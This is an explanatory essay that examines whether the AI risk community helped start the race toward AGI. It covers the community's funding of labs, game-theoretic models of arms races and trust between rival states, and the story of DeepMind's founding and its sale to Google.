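# Did the AI risk community help start the AI race?

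## What is the AI risk community accused of?

Critics accuse the artificial intelligence (AI) risk community of helping to start the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match people across most intellectual work. The community is a loose network of researchers, donors, online forums and institutes whose members treat catastrophe from advanced AI as a leading concern. It took shape in the early 2000s, some ten years before anyone founded the specialist companies now in the race, the best known of which are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many in the community had hoped to avoid such a race, since a developer who fears a rival has reason to hurry and to skimp on safety. Yet some members gave money to the companies, founded them or went to work for them, and some later argued that the United States should keep advanced chips out of China.

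Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made a similar claim, but as praise. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists this quote first in its evidence. Yudkowsky is a self-taught researcher who expects a machine much smarter than people to kill them. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize.

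The post is difficult to use as evidence. Yudkowsky had said on a podcast that he cried alone at night after OpenAI's creation, and *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests that Altman may have been trolling him. Altman's company also benefits if people believe that its fiercest opponent actually helped it. But a history in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) supports part of his account, reporting that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel when few people cared about AI. His claim about OpenAI is harder to check, and "more than anyone else" is surely an exaggeration, given how many people worked on the technology itself.

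### The community and its money

Yudkowsky founded the community's first institute, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. The online *Timeline of AI safety* says its official purpose until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Its staff turned to reducing the risk from unfriendly AI only later. So the hope that careful people might build dangerous AI first, and build it well, is as old as the community and predates the AI companies.

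A second centre formed at Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. The economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote much of it. In 2009 Yudkowsky set up LessWrong, whose regulars call themselves rationalists. One participant recalls only about twenty committed people in the southern Bay Area that year, though many more commented online.

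Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much larger audience. It describes how a machine that can improve itself might quickly go from below human ability to far above it, and why its makers might then lose control of it. By then the community had close ties with effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence to choose how to do the most good. Many effective altruists are also longtermists. Scientific American's *‘Longtermism’ Movement Misses the Importance of War* explains that longtermists believe people should care about those who might live in the future as well as those alive today. Extinction would prevent those future people from ever living, so a longtermist can place a very high value on even a small reduction in its probability. This reasoning led EA, which is better known for funding malaria nets, to spend heavily on AI.

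Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were the main early donors. Thiel seems to have stopped giving after 2015. In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which draws on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, made AI safety a priority. It soon outspent everyone else. The chronology lists a grant of $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, eight times the $3.75 million that MIRI received that year. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Tallinn gave $15–20 million in 2021, a lot of it for AI safety. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX opened its own fund, and people from FTX and its sister firm Alameda Research led a very large investment in Anthropic some months before FTX collapsed.

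A lab and a Washington think tank thus received two of the largest cheques. Both figure in what follows.

### Three charges

Critics accuse the community of helping to create and finance rival companies. Two examples are Yudkowsky's introduction to Thiel and Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Altman and Elon Musk backed OpenAI partly because they distrusted DeepMind, by then a part of Google. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021, in large part because they thought OpenAI's leaders took the danger too lightly. The founders offered each new lab as a safer alternative to an existing one, but critics say each gave the others another company to compete with. A reader commenting on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities* argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and a company Musk was then planning made coordination harder, whatever else they did.

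The community is also accused of speeding up AI through its research, its staff and its warnings. Some safety research makes AI systems more useful as well as better behaved. The obvious example is training a model on people's judgements of its answers, which turned erratic text generators into products that the public would pay for. According to The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*, Thiel reportedly told Altman before the latter's brief dismissal in November 2023 that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company". Thiel was no doubt exaggerating, and he was complaining about the community's power to slow OpenAI down. But if he was even roughly right, many people who feared AGI were also helping to build it.

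The strangest accusation, made in the LessWrong post, is that talk of doom draws talented people towards AI. Some of them hear that a machine could end the world and conclude that it must be fascinating to work on, that a race is under way, or that someone will build it regardless. Their progress then makes the talk of doom more convincing. The writer was confident of the individual facts but much less confident that they added up to a useful picture, and noted that the warnings could speed up AI and still be correct. Readers objected that silence would not have stopped anyone. One asked what the people who foresaw the danger were supposed to do, if describing it only made others want to build it. That is a fair defence of people who only wrote warnings, but a much weaker defence of those who wrote warnings and then took jobs building AI.

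The accusation concerning China is that the community helped turn AI development into a contest between states. Jacob Davis made it in two articles for the American socialist magazine Jacobin. *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) claimed that public documents showed that longtermists were "key players" in President Biden's October 2022 decision to restrict semiconductor exports. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) went further, claiming that the controls showed every sign of careful direction by CSET, whose members and alumni had moved into senior White House posts.

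By August 2026 the same magazine was criticizing Silicon Valley as a whole. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) argues that the industry uses fear of China to fend off regulation. It opens with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose 2024 treatise *Situational Awareness* presented superintelligence as a race between the United States and China for the future of the free world. A critic can hold both views, but Davis blames longtermists who wanted the controls because they feared AI, while the later article blames executives who want to avoid controls on themselves.

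These accusers disagree about AI. Many on the left doubt that it threatens humanity and find the belief itself suspect. In 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres traced the pursuit of AGI to seven connected ideologies, including effective altruism and longtermism. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* summarises their argument. Some specialists on China object that people who frame AI as a race misread what Beijing wants. Critics inside the community fully share its fears, and the founding and speed-up charges trouble them so much because, if AGI may kill everyone, bringing it closer is about the worst thing a person could do. Davis worries mainly about conflict between the United States and China, and he would have the same complaint if AGI never arrived.

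### Who belongs?

The AI risk community has no formal membership, so much of the dispute is over whose actions count. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, is the standard hard case. Davis counted him among the longtermists behind the hawkish policy because of his philanthropy, Schmidt Futures, and his donation to Future Forward, a Democratic political fund. Effective altruists who discussed the article in 2023 disagreed about him. Several said that Schmidt had never endorsed longtermism and had worked in technology long before their movement existed. To them, he seemed to see AI much as an earlier generation had seen the atomic bomb, as something dangerous that America had better have before its rivals, and his donation to Future Forward looked like an attempt to defeat Donald Trump. Others answered that he had recently begun to describe AI as an existential risk, meaning one that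 threatens humanity's survival, and that Schmidt Futures funded some effective altruist projects, though nobody could show that it funded many.

One participant argued that most longtermists worry about AI, but that doesn't mean everyone who worries about AI is a longtermist. This is correct, but a little too convenient as a defence of the community. Another participant noticed that organisations with longtermist origins kept becoming competitors in the AI race, and suspected that the movement was disowning people once they did harm. If it disowns all of them, its members will never learn what effects it has.

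A third suggestion was to judge membership by a person's ties rather than their beliefs, because ties leave better records. By that test, Jason Matheny, who founded CSET and later ran the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute, has a much stronger claim to membership than Schmidt. This method seems sounder. People who ran the community's institutes, lived on its grants or made their names on its forums belong to it, whatever they call themselves, while those who only took up its arguments are better described as people it influenced.

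Altman was influenced by the AI risk community but is not a member of it. In *The man who unleashed AI on an unsuspecting Silicon Valley* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023), he says that being scared of the technology makes him alert to its risks. He also sent a draft of OpenAI's plan for AGI to a critic in the community, who reported in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* that Altman had reworded some sentences to leave room for other opinions but had not changed his own on the points that mattered. The NonZero Newsletter places him among those who think researchers can find a way to keep a superintelligence on humanity's side, whereas Yudkowsky wants progress to stop. Many community members share Altman's optimism, so it doesn't rule him out as a member, but his career was in start-ups and he has no history in the community.

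Musk's membership in the community is less clear. The chronology lists him with Open Philanthropy as a key funder of AI safety between 2013 and 2022, and he spent years warning the public that AI was dangerous. He also helped start OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and by early 2023 he was preparing a new company to counter OpenAI, which dismayed people who had once welcomed his money. He counts as a donor to the community, and his companies count as its work only where its members advised, staffed or funded them.

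### Three tests

Each charge bundles together three claims that need different evidence.

The participation test is whether members of the community did the thing in question. Letters, grant records and job histories can usually settle this, and the community's defenders often concede that members did it. For example, one effective altruist who rejected most of Davis's first article agreed that CSET had contributed heavily to the chip controls.

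The counterfactual test is to compare what happened with what would have happened without them. Nobody can observe the alternative, so the answer depends on judgements about who else was ready to act. Some readers of the LessWrong post thought that profit would have produced the same race anyway, and that OpenAI might not have been pivotal even if Yudkowsky was pivotal to OpenAI. Another thought OpenAI had clearly made the technology arrive sooner. A new lab may also add a competitor without changing the date of AGI, or it may set better habits for the whole industry. Some in the community say DeepMind and OpenAI set better habits, because a finance firm or a more mercenary technology company might otherwise have led the field.

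Under the fault test, people are to blame if they acted unreasonably, given what they knew and the choices open to them. The effective altruist who answered Davis wrote that whether CSET's work was a good idea at the time probably depends on one's view of the risk from AI, regardless of what the controls went on to do. A commenter on LessWrong drew a comparison with physics, arguing that nobody can blame Einstein's 1905 paper for Hiroshima, and that even blaming the letter that warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons requires a careful look at how else the war might have gone. The comparison is a fairly good defense of Bostrom, and of Yudkowsky as a writer. It is a weaker defense of the founders and funders of laboratories, because the physicists of 1905 had no literature on the dangers of an arms race, and the people who started OpenAI and Anthropic did.

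## How can people who fear a race make it worse?

Part of that literature came from the community itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a small mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Bostrom's institute at Oxford published the paper, and MIRI told its readers that Carl Shulman had worked on it while he was a research fellow there. So by October 2013, two years before OpenAI existed, both of the community's main institutes had contributed to an account of how such a race goes wrong. Much current criticism of new labs, distrust between labs and talk of China amounts to a claim that somebody changed one of the model's quantities in a way that makes the race more dangerous.

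### Why the teams cut corners

Each of n teams has some skill at building AI, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner builds an AI.

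Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. When µ is large, the most skilled team usually wins whatever the others do, so cutting corners gains little, but when µ is small, a slightly more reckless team can overtake a better one. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival winning. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI itself, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe one. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

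In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Every team therefore faces the same choice and chooses the same safety level, s, so each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

Now suppose one team trims its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of s × e, so the trim gains it ε × s × e/µ. The price is a slightly higher chance of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the price, and that gives

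s = µ / (n × e),

with a ceiling of 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

A team in a crowded field seldom wins, so it seldom suffers from its own recklessness, but it gains as much from each cut to safety as it would in a field of two. Adding teams therefore makes every team more careless, even if the newcomers are no worse than the rest.

If µ = 2 and e = 0.8, the formula gives 1.25 for two teams, so both take full precautions and there is no risk. With three teams, safety falls to 0.83 and the risk rises to about 17%. With five, the risk is 50%. If those five teams minded each other's success half as much (e = 0.4), safety would return to 1 and the risk would disappear.

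### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own skill, and when each team knows every team's skill. The table shows the results of their formulas for the same example.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any skill | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.8 | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| 3 teams, e = 0.8 | 17% | 42% | 46% |
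| 5 teams, e = 0.8 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.4 | 0% | 36% | 39% |

In every row, the danger rises as teams know more about each other's skills and their own. Teams that know only their own skill take risks when they are weak, because they need the speed. When all skills are public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second-best team divided by e. At e = 0.8, a leader that is 0.8 ahead takes full precautions, while one that is 0.2 ahead takes a quarter of them.

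Extra teams can instead make the race safer if teams know only their own skill and µ is high, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

The finding on information depends on the earlier model's assumption that the top score wins for certain. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) objected that this is a strong assumption about research. In their version luck plays a part, and a quantity they call decisiveness sets how much a small advantage improves the odds of winning. Public knowledge is still more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness and enmity are high, but it is safer when decisiveness is lower, because a team that finds itself far behind competes less.

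In the 2013 model, teams also choose their precautions only once, and cannot watch each other, slow down together or punish cheating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any moment, which reverses the conclusion about secrecy. A firm that can hide its progress until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain. This model seems the better guide to labs that study one another's products every week.

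The 2013 model has two other gaps that matter for the charges against the community. It takes the number of teams as given, so it cannot be used to tell whether a new lab adds a competitor or replaces one that would have appeared anyway. It also leaves out timing, so it can represent a race becoming more careless but not AI arriving sooner.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing labs that take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared limit on research would stretch this to 69 months. Gan took the 18 months, and the 75% chance of catastrophe that goes with them, from another group's scenario, and chose how strongly the labs respond to competition so that they would race at that speed. The figures therefore illustrate the mechanism and are not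 forecasts. The same is true of the 17% and 50% above, since nobody has measured µ or e.

### A race that neither side wants

Unlike the teams in the 2013 model, governments can decline to race, at least in principle, but they may race anyway because they don't trust each other to hold back. Suppose the United States and China each choose between holding back from superintelligence and racing towards it. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races.

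Each country would hold back if it were sure the other would, because 4 is better than 3, and would race if it were sure the other would, because 2 is better than 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects. If p is the probability that the other side holds back, the expected payoff is 4p for holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, for racing. Holding back is better only if p is above two-thirds. A government that is 60% sure its rival will hold back will therefore race, even though it would prefer mutual restraint and thinks its rival probably would too.

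In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Changing the 3 to a 5 would turn this game into one, and then no amount of trust would help. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a superintelligence race is a trust problem, not a prisoner's dilemma. People want to race because they think the winner will gain a decisive military advantage. But a technology that strong would also give the side that was behind a reason to attack before it was finished, would be ruinous if it escaped control, and could put its owners beyond the reach of their own country's laws.

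How confident one side must be that the other will hold back depends on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman's example gives 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. Restraint is then the better choice if the probability that the other side holds back is above one-ninth. Much of the disagreement between people who want a treaty and people who want to win is about how high the real threshold is. Katzke and Futerman admit that a frightened government may have reason to race. A government that cares only about its own survival will build the AI if it puts the risk of losing control of it at 10% and the chance that China will otherwise build one at 20%.

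Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern between firms. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, restraint is a possible outcome but all-out racing is not. In between, either can happen, even with the same payoffs.

### How talk of a race comes true

Suppose Washington is 80% confident that China will hold back. Restraint is then worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so Washington holds back. A series of reports and speeches about China's determination to win lowers Washington's confidence to 60%. Restraint is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so Washington begins to race. Beijing sees this, concludes that the Americans will not hold back, and races too. Each side gets 2 instead of 4. The speakers can now cite China's large programme as proof that they were right, although China's plans had not changed when they spoke.

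Mistaken beliefs have driven arms races. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that in 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 American officials learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles, while the United States had 40. By 1965 the United States had over 1,000. The atomic bomb is a closer parallel to the AI case, because the false belief about missiles came largely from Soviet boasting. Albert Einstein helped alert President Roosevelt because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. In 1947 Newsweek quoted him as saying that, had he known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

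In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think something similar could happen with AI. They see little sign that China is now racing to superintelligence, and none of the secrecy that surrounded early nuclear work. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold.

This mechanism alone doesn't show that anyone who warned of a race was at fault. If China is already set on racing, an American who says so is giving good advice, because holding back alone is the worst outcome in the game. Talk of a race does the damage described here only if it makes the other side look less willing to hold back than it really is, or if it persuades people who could still have changed their minds that a race is inevitable. So a fair judgement of the people who warned about China requires some idea of what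 Beijing intended at the time, which is much harder to establish than what the Americans said.

### Four ways to change a race

People who warn about a race can make it worse by making victory look more valuable. Suppose a government comes to believe that racing alone is worth 3.8 rather than 3, because the winner will dominate the world. It will then hold back only if it is more than 91% sure that its rival will too. People who warn about superintelligence can hardly avoid raising its perceived value to some extent, because it would have to be very powerful to be as dangerous as they say.

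But they also advertise the danger, which makes racing less attractive. If the warnings take 1 off the value of racing, whether alone or together, the threshold falls from two-thirds to one-third. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a more detailed model of two states. Racing becomes more attractive as the winner's advantage grows and as states become surer that superintelligence is possible, and less attractive as the cost of losing control rises. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the direction of these effects is hardly surprising. The effect of a warning therefore depends on which parts of it the listener believes. It gives them a reason to race if they accept that superintelligence is possible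 soon and would be decisive, but dismiss the risk of losing control.

An advocate can add a competitor or help someone else add one, which raises n in the 2013 formula. The new competitor can also shrink the leader's margin, which can do more harm than raising n when skills are public. In the earlier example, a newcomer that cut the leader's margin from 0.8 to 0.2 would make the leader drop three-quarters of its precautions, even if the newcomer never won. In Gan's model, each additional lab also gives the others more reason to hurry, as long as the industry's total danger at a given level of research does not depend on the number of labs.

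The newcomer may still do good, and the model can be adapted to show how. Suppose that one team will take precautions of only 0.2 whatever anyone else does. Alone, it creates an 80% risk of disaster. A second team, with skill drawn from the same range (µ = 2) and no enmity, would do best to choose a safety of about 0.87, which would cut the risk to 65%. This is the basic argument for a careful entrant, which Anthropic's defenders make, and it depends on the reckless team not becoming more reckless in response. The second team still chooses a safety below 1 because it fears that the reckless team will win.

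That example also shows that fear can have the same effect as enmity, which is the third thing an advocate can raise. In the original model, a team hurries because it would hate to see a rival succeed. A team that wishes its rivals well but thinks they are careless has the same reason to hurry, and this kind of distrust is common among people who worry about AI. Examples include Altman and Musk's distrust of DeepMind and the Amodeis' distrust of OpenAI's leaders, whether or not either was justified. The belief that a Chinese victory would be a calamity even if the AI were perfectly safe gives a team the same reason to hurry.

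Enmity complicates the argument that a larger American lead would leave more time for precautions. The leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, so a policy that doubles both leaves safety unchanged. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, in an earlier model by Stafford and others, a wider gap lowers the danger when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high.

Lastly, an advocate can change what the competitors believe about each other, as in the example of Washington and Beijing. There is a little evidence that people respond to such beliefs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), volunteers played in pairs, each choosing between safe and unsafe development in every round. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it increased the player's own risk of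 a setback at the end. The experimenters had expected people to become more careful as the maximum risk rose, but found no significant difference between a maximum of 60% and one of 90%. Players were more likely to make an unsafe choice when their opponent had just made one. Those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks than those in front.

The experimenters found these patterns in an exploratory analysis, after the hypotheses they had registered in advance failed. The players were risking their own winnings, not other people's lives, so the result may not carry over to the heads of AI companies. If it does, telling a lab or a government that its rival is cutting corners and pulling ahead may push it toward recklessness more than a higher estimate of the danger pushes it toward caution.

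## What part did AI risk advocates play in founding DeepMind?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, a goal that few investors then took seriously. People in the AI risk community helped them from the start. Legg had spent years in the community's online discussions, the founders reached their first large investor through its conference, and Jaan Tallinn, one of its main early donors, invested in 2011. The disagreement is about how much this help mattered and whether it was wise to give it.

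Most of this story comes from two accounts. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history that draws on interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, credits Yudkowsky with introducing Hassabis to Peter Thiel. *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is a biography of Hassabis by Sebastian Mallaby. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours and also interviewed his rivals and an estranged co-founder, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. He openly admires Hassabis, which may tilt the story a little towards Hassabis and the people who believed in him.

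### Legg, Hassabis and the 2010 summit

Long before Legg co-founded DeepMind, he knew Yudkowsky's circle and wrote to SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky set up in 2001. Émile P. Torres notes in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) that the list's advertised topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the moment when AI begins to redesign itself and soon far outstrips people. So Legg learned about the Singularity among people who wanted it to arrive sooner.

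In an interview with Ferriss (2026), *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby called a talk that Legg gave in 2009 the cause of DeepMind's founding. By Mallaby's account, Legg predicted superintelligence by 2030 because algorithms, data and computers were all improving, then smiled as he said that people might not be able to control it. When someone in the audience asked how to stop it, Legg laughed and repeated the question. Mallaby read the laughter as a natural reaction to an idea too absurd to absorb. Legg took the risk seriously enough to write on LessWrong, a year after the founding, that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

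Mallaby's claim about the talk is probably too simple. Hassabis, who met Legg when both were researchers at University College London, had wanted to build powerful AI since he was 17. That was in about 1993, seven years before Yudkowsky founded his institute. Mallaby thinks Hassabis would have happily pursued this goal at a university if he could have. Legg may have persuaded him that powerful AI could be built soon, and Legg certainly brought the connections.

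The most useful connection was the Singularity Summit, a conference on the promise and danger of AGI that Yudkowsky, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil started in 2006. Hassabis and Legg both spoke there in 2010. Hassabis told Metz and colleagues that he had prepared for a year to meet Thiel and planned to win his attention with chess. Hassabis had once ranked second in the world among players under 14. When he arrived at a party in Thiel's San Francisco house, he found a chessboard in the living room.

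The accounts differ on how Hassabis reached Thiel. Metz and colleagues mention only Yudkowsky's introduction. Millicosm's *Book Review*, which summarises Mallaby, adds that Legg first introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the summit, and that Yudkowsky then introduced both founders to Thiel. Torres mentions no personal introduction and has Hassabis following Thiel home after the event to ask for money. These versions are easy to reconcile, since Yudkowsky could have made the introduction at the summit and Hassabis could have made his pitch at the house. All of them involve the summit or one of its founders, and they support the claim in Altman's 2023 post that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind raise money.

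The accounts also disagree about the size of the investment. Metz and colleagues give £1.4 million, or roughly $2.25 million, Mallaby says $2 million, and Torres says $1.85 million. By Mallaby's figures, the investment valued DeepMind at $4 million, so Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, got half of the company.

### What the investors thought they were buying

Some of DeepMind's first backers feared AGI and wanted an early say in how it turned out, but the evidence suggests that Founders Fund had other motives. Mallaby told Ferriss that the deal's real champion was Luke Nosek, one of Thiel's partners, who had pushed the firm to bet heavily on Elon Musk's SpaceX and was looking for the next Musk. When his partners objected to DeepMind being in London, Nosek offered to fly there for board meetings. Thiel was more detached. According to a LessWrong review of Mallaby's biography, he was comfortable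 with the investment partly because so few others would have made it.

Thiel also disliked having his partners sit on boards, because he thought start-ups should succeed or fail on their own. So his firm, which bought half of DeepMind, had little interest in steering it, whatever he thought about the dangers of AI. Nosek did attend the meetings, but Mallaby portrays him as an enthusiast for Hassabis, and nothing in that portrait suggests he was watching for those dangers.

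Musk's investment fits the safety story much better. He met Hassabis about two years after the first investment, at a conference that Thiel's fund organised, and the two later had lunch at SpaceX. Musk explained that he wanted to colonise Mars so that people could escape disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed them there. Musk had not thought of that. Alarmed, he soon invested to be closer to the technology. This is a clear example of how a warning about AI can speed it up, although Hassabis was selling shares in his lab when he gave the warning.

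According to Metz and colleagues, DeepMind's founders believed that understanding AI's risks put them in a unique position to protect the world from them. Suleyman told the reporters that he saw no contradiction, since the aim was to reduce AI's downsides, not to halt it. The AI risk community had long hoped that careful people would build dangerous AI first, and the founders offered the same hope as a reason to start a company.

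### The sale to Google

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he considered the best way to stop its technology from becoming dangerous. He gave up on independence after an auction in 2012. Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two of his students had published a striking paper on recognising objects in pictures, and they offered to work for the highest bidder. DeepMind bid but soon dropped out. Google won at $44 million, with the Chinese company Baidu still bidding. Hassabis concluded that he could not compete with such companies for researchers.

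Hassabis was also short of patient investors. Partners at Founders Fund had begun to ask what the product would be, which he thought showed they had not understood AGI. The firm backed out of leading the third funding round at the last minute and invested a smaller amount. The LessWrong reviewer says that by late 2012 Thiel had given up on further investment because AI had become expensive and fashionable. Both accounts could be true if Thiel lost interest while his partners kept investing modestly. Either way, the money raised through the community's conference was enough to start an AGI company but not to sustain it.

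Google and Facebook both wanted DeepMind. The founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Suleyman was the keenest on a safety board, according to the LessWrong review. Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders a larger payout but refused the conditions. Google accepted them and paid $650 million in 2014. The founders gave up money for their safety terms, which is better evidence of sincerity than anything they said in interviews. Hassabis still made $136 million (Knowles 2026, *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*) and kept DeepMind in London, where he ran it largely as he chose.

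The terms did much less than the founders hoped. The ethics board, which they had created to make AGI safer, first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room beside Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk attended, though he had argued bitterly about AI with Google's chief executive, Larry Page, about a month earlier, and no longer had a stake in DeepMind because Google had bought the whole company. By the end of the year, partly because he distrusted Hassabis, he had helped start OpenAI, which became DeepMind's chief competitor.

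The military condition also looks weaker now. In February 2025 Google removed a pledge not to develop AI for weapons from its published principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the change. That pledge was separate from the 2014 sale terms, but it would be odd for Google to keep the older promise in full after abandoning the newer one.

Only the founders' personal authority inside Google remained, and that is weaker now too. In August 2026 Hassabis was handing over day-to-day control of the lab, as Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), just as Google's leaders were signalling that AGI was within reach.

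DeepMind's research may well have been safer inside Google, with its founders still in charge of it, than it would have been with a buyer that refused every condition. But the founders could have got such terms only while Google still wanted something from them. After the sale, the board depended on the goodwill of the company it was supposed to restrain.

### Tallinn and the charge of hypocrisy

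Torres argues that nobody has done more to speed up the race to AGI than the people who warn that it could kill everyone, and gives Tallinn as the first example. Tallinn was convinced of the danger by Yudkowsky's blog posts and has called AGI by far the biggest risk of this century. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and was among the first to sign its 2023 open letter, which asked all labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. But he also invested in DeepMind in 2011 and in Anthropic in 2021. Torres recalls Noam Chomsky's remark that the easy way for America to reduce terrorism was to stop taking part in it, and asks why Tallinn doesn't do the same with AI.

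Torres argues that many in the AI risk community believe somebody will build AGI eventually, so it had better be them. Torres attributes this belief largely to vanity about their own intelligence, and compares them to people who drill a hole in a boat and then demand to be captain. Torres quotes Tallinn on the danger of AI but not on his reasons for investing in DeepMind.

Tallinn's investments can be defended on two grounds. One is that an investor who cares about safety displaces one who doesn't, so the lab gets the same amount of money from a better source. The other is that a shareholder gets information and a hearing that an outside critic would not. Someone who accepted both claims could consistently fund a lab and a campaign to pause all labs, without thinking the race is good. Hypocrisy therefore seems the wrong charge, especially since Tallinn was not yet asking anyone to stop in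 2011.

The claim about displacing other money is weak for DeepMind, though, because an investor displaces others only if others are willing to invest, and in 2010 almost none were. Before Thiel, the closest Hassabis had come to a real investor was David Gammon, an eccentric financier who told Mallaby that building AGI had a deeply religious aspect and was a search for God's algorithm. Tallinn invested after Founders Fund, when the company already existed, so his investment mattered less than Thiel's, but it probably left DeepMind somewhat better funded than it would otherwise have been.

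The case that Tallinn had influence as an investor is stronger in principle, since DeepMind had few backers and its founders shared his concerns. But that also meant they had little need for him to raise the subject, and his rights as a shareholder ended when Google bought the company. This was foreseeable, because start-ups that take venture capital usually end in a sale or a stock-market listing so that investors can get their money back. Someone who buys shares to monitor a technology will therefore probably lose the ability to do so just as the technology becomes valuable.

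Torres could have made a stronger complaint on these grounds by pointing out that Tallinn made a similar bet on Anthropic in 2021, seven years after the Google sale had shown how little influence a stake could secure. Whether Anthropic's different structure answers this complaint depends on that company's record. On DeepMind alone, Tallinn's 2011 investment is best judged a defensible gamble, since he had few precedents to learn from, though it gave him little say over what followed.

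### How much did the community supply?

The AI risk community supplied very little of DeepMind's money. Mallaby estimates that Google spent close to $10 billion on DeepMind's research in the ten years after the sale, about five thousand times the first investment. Even that first investment was only loosely the community's money. Thiel had strong ties to the community, but his firm was hoping for a profit and Nosek wanted a great founder.

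The community's main contribution was access to investors when DeepMind had almost no alternative. AGI was so unfashionable that a conference for people who took it seriously was one of the few places where someone proposing to build it could meet a billionaire willing to listen. The first deal led to others, since Musk met Hassabis at an event that Thiel's fund had organised. The community's credibility mattered much less to Google, where Page became interested after he saw DeepMind's system teach itself to play Atari games.

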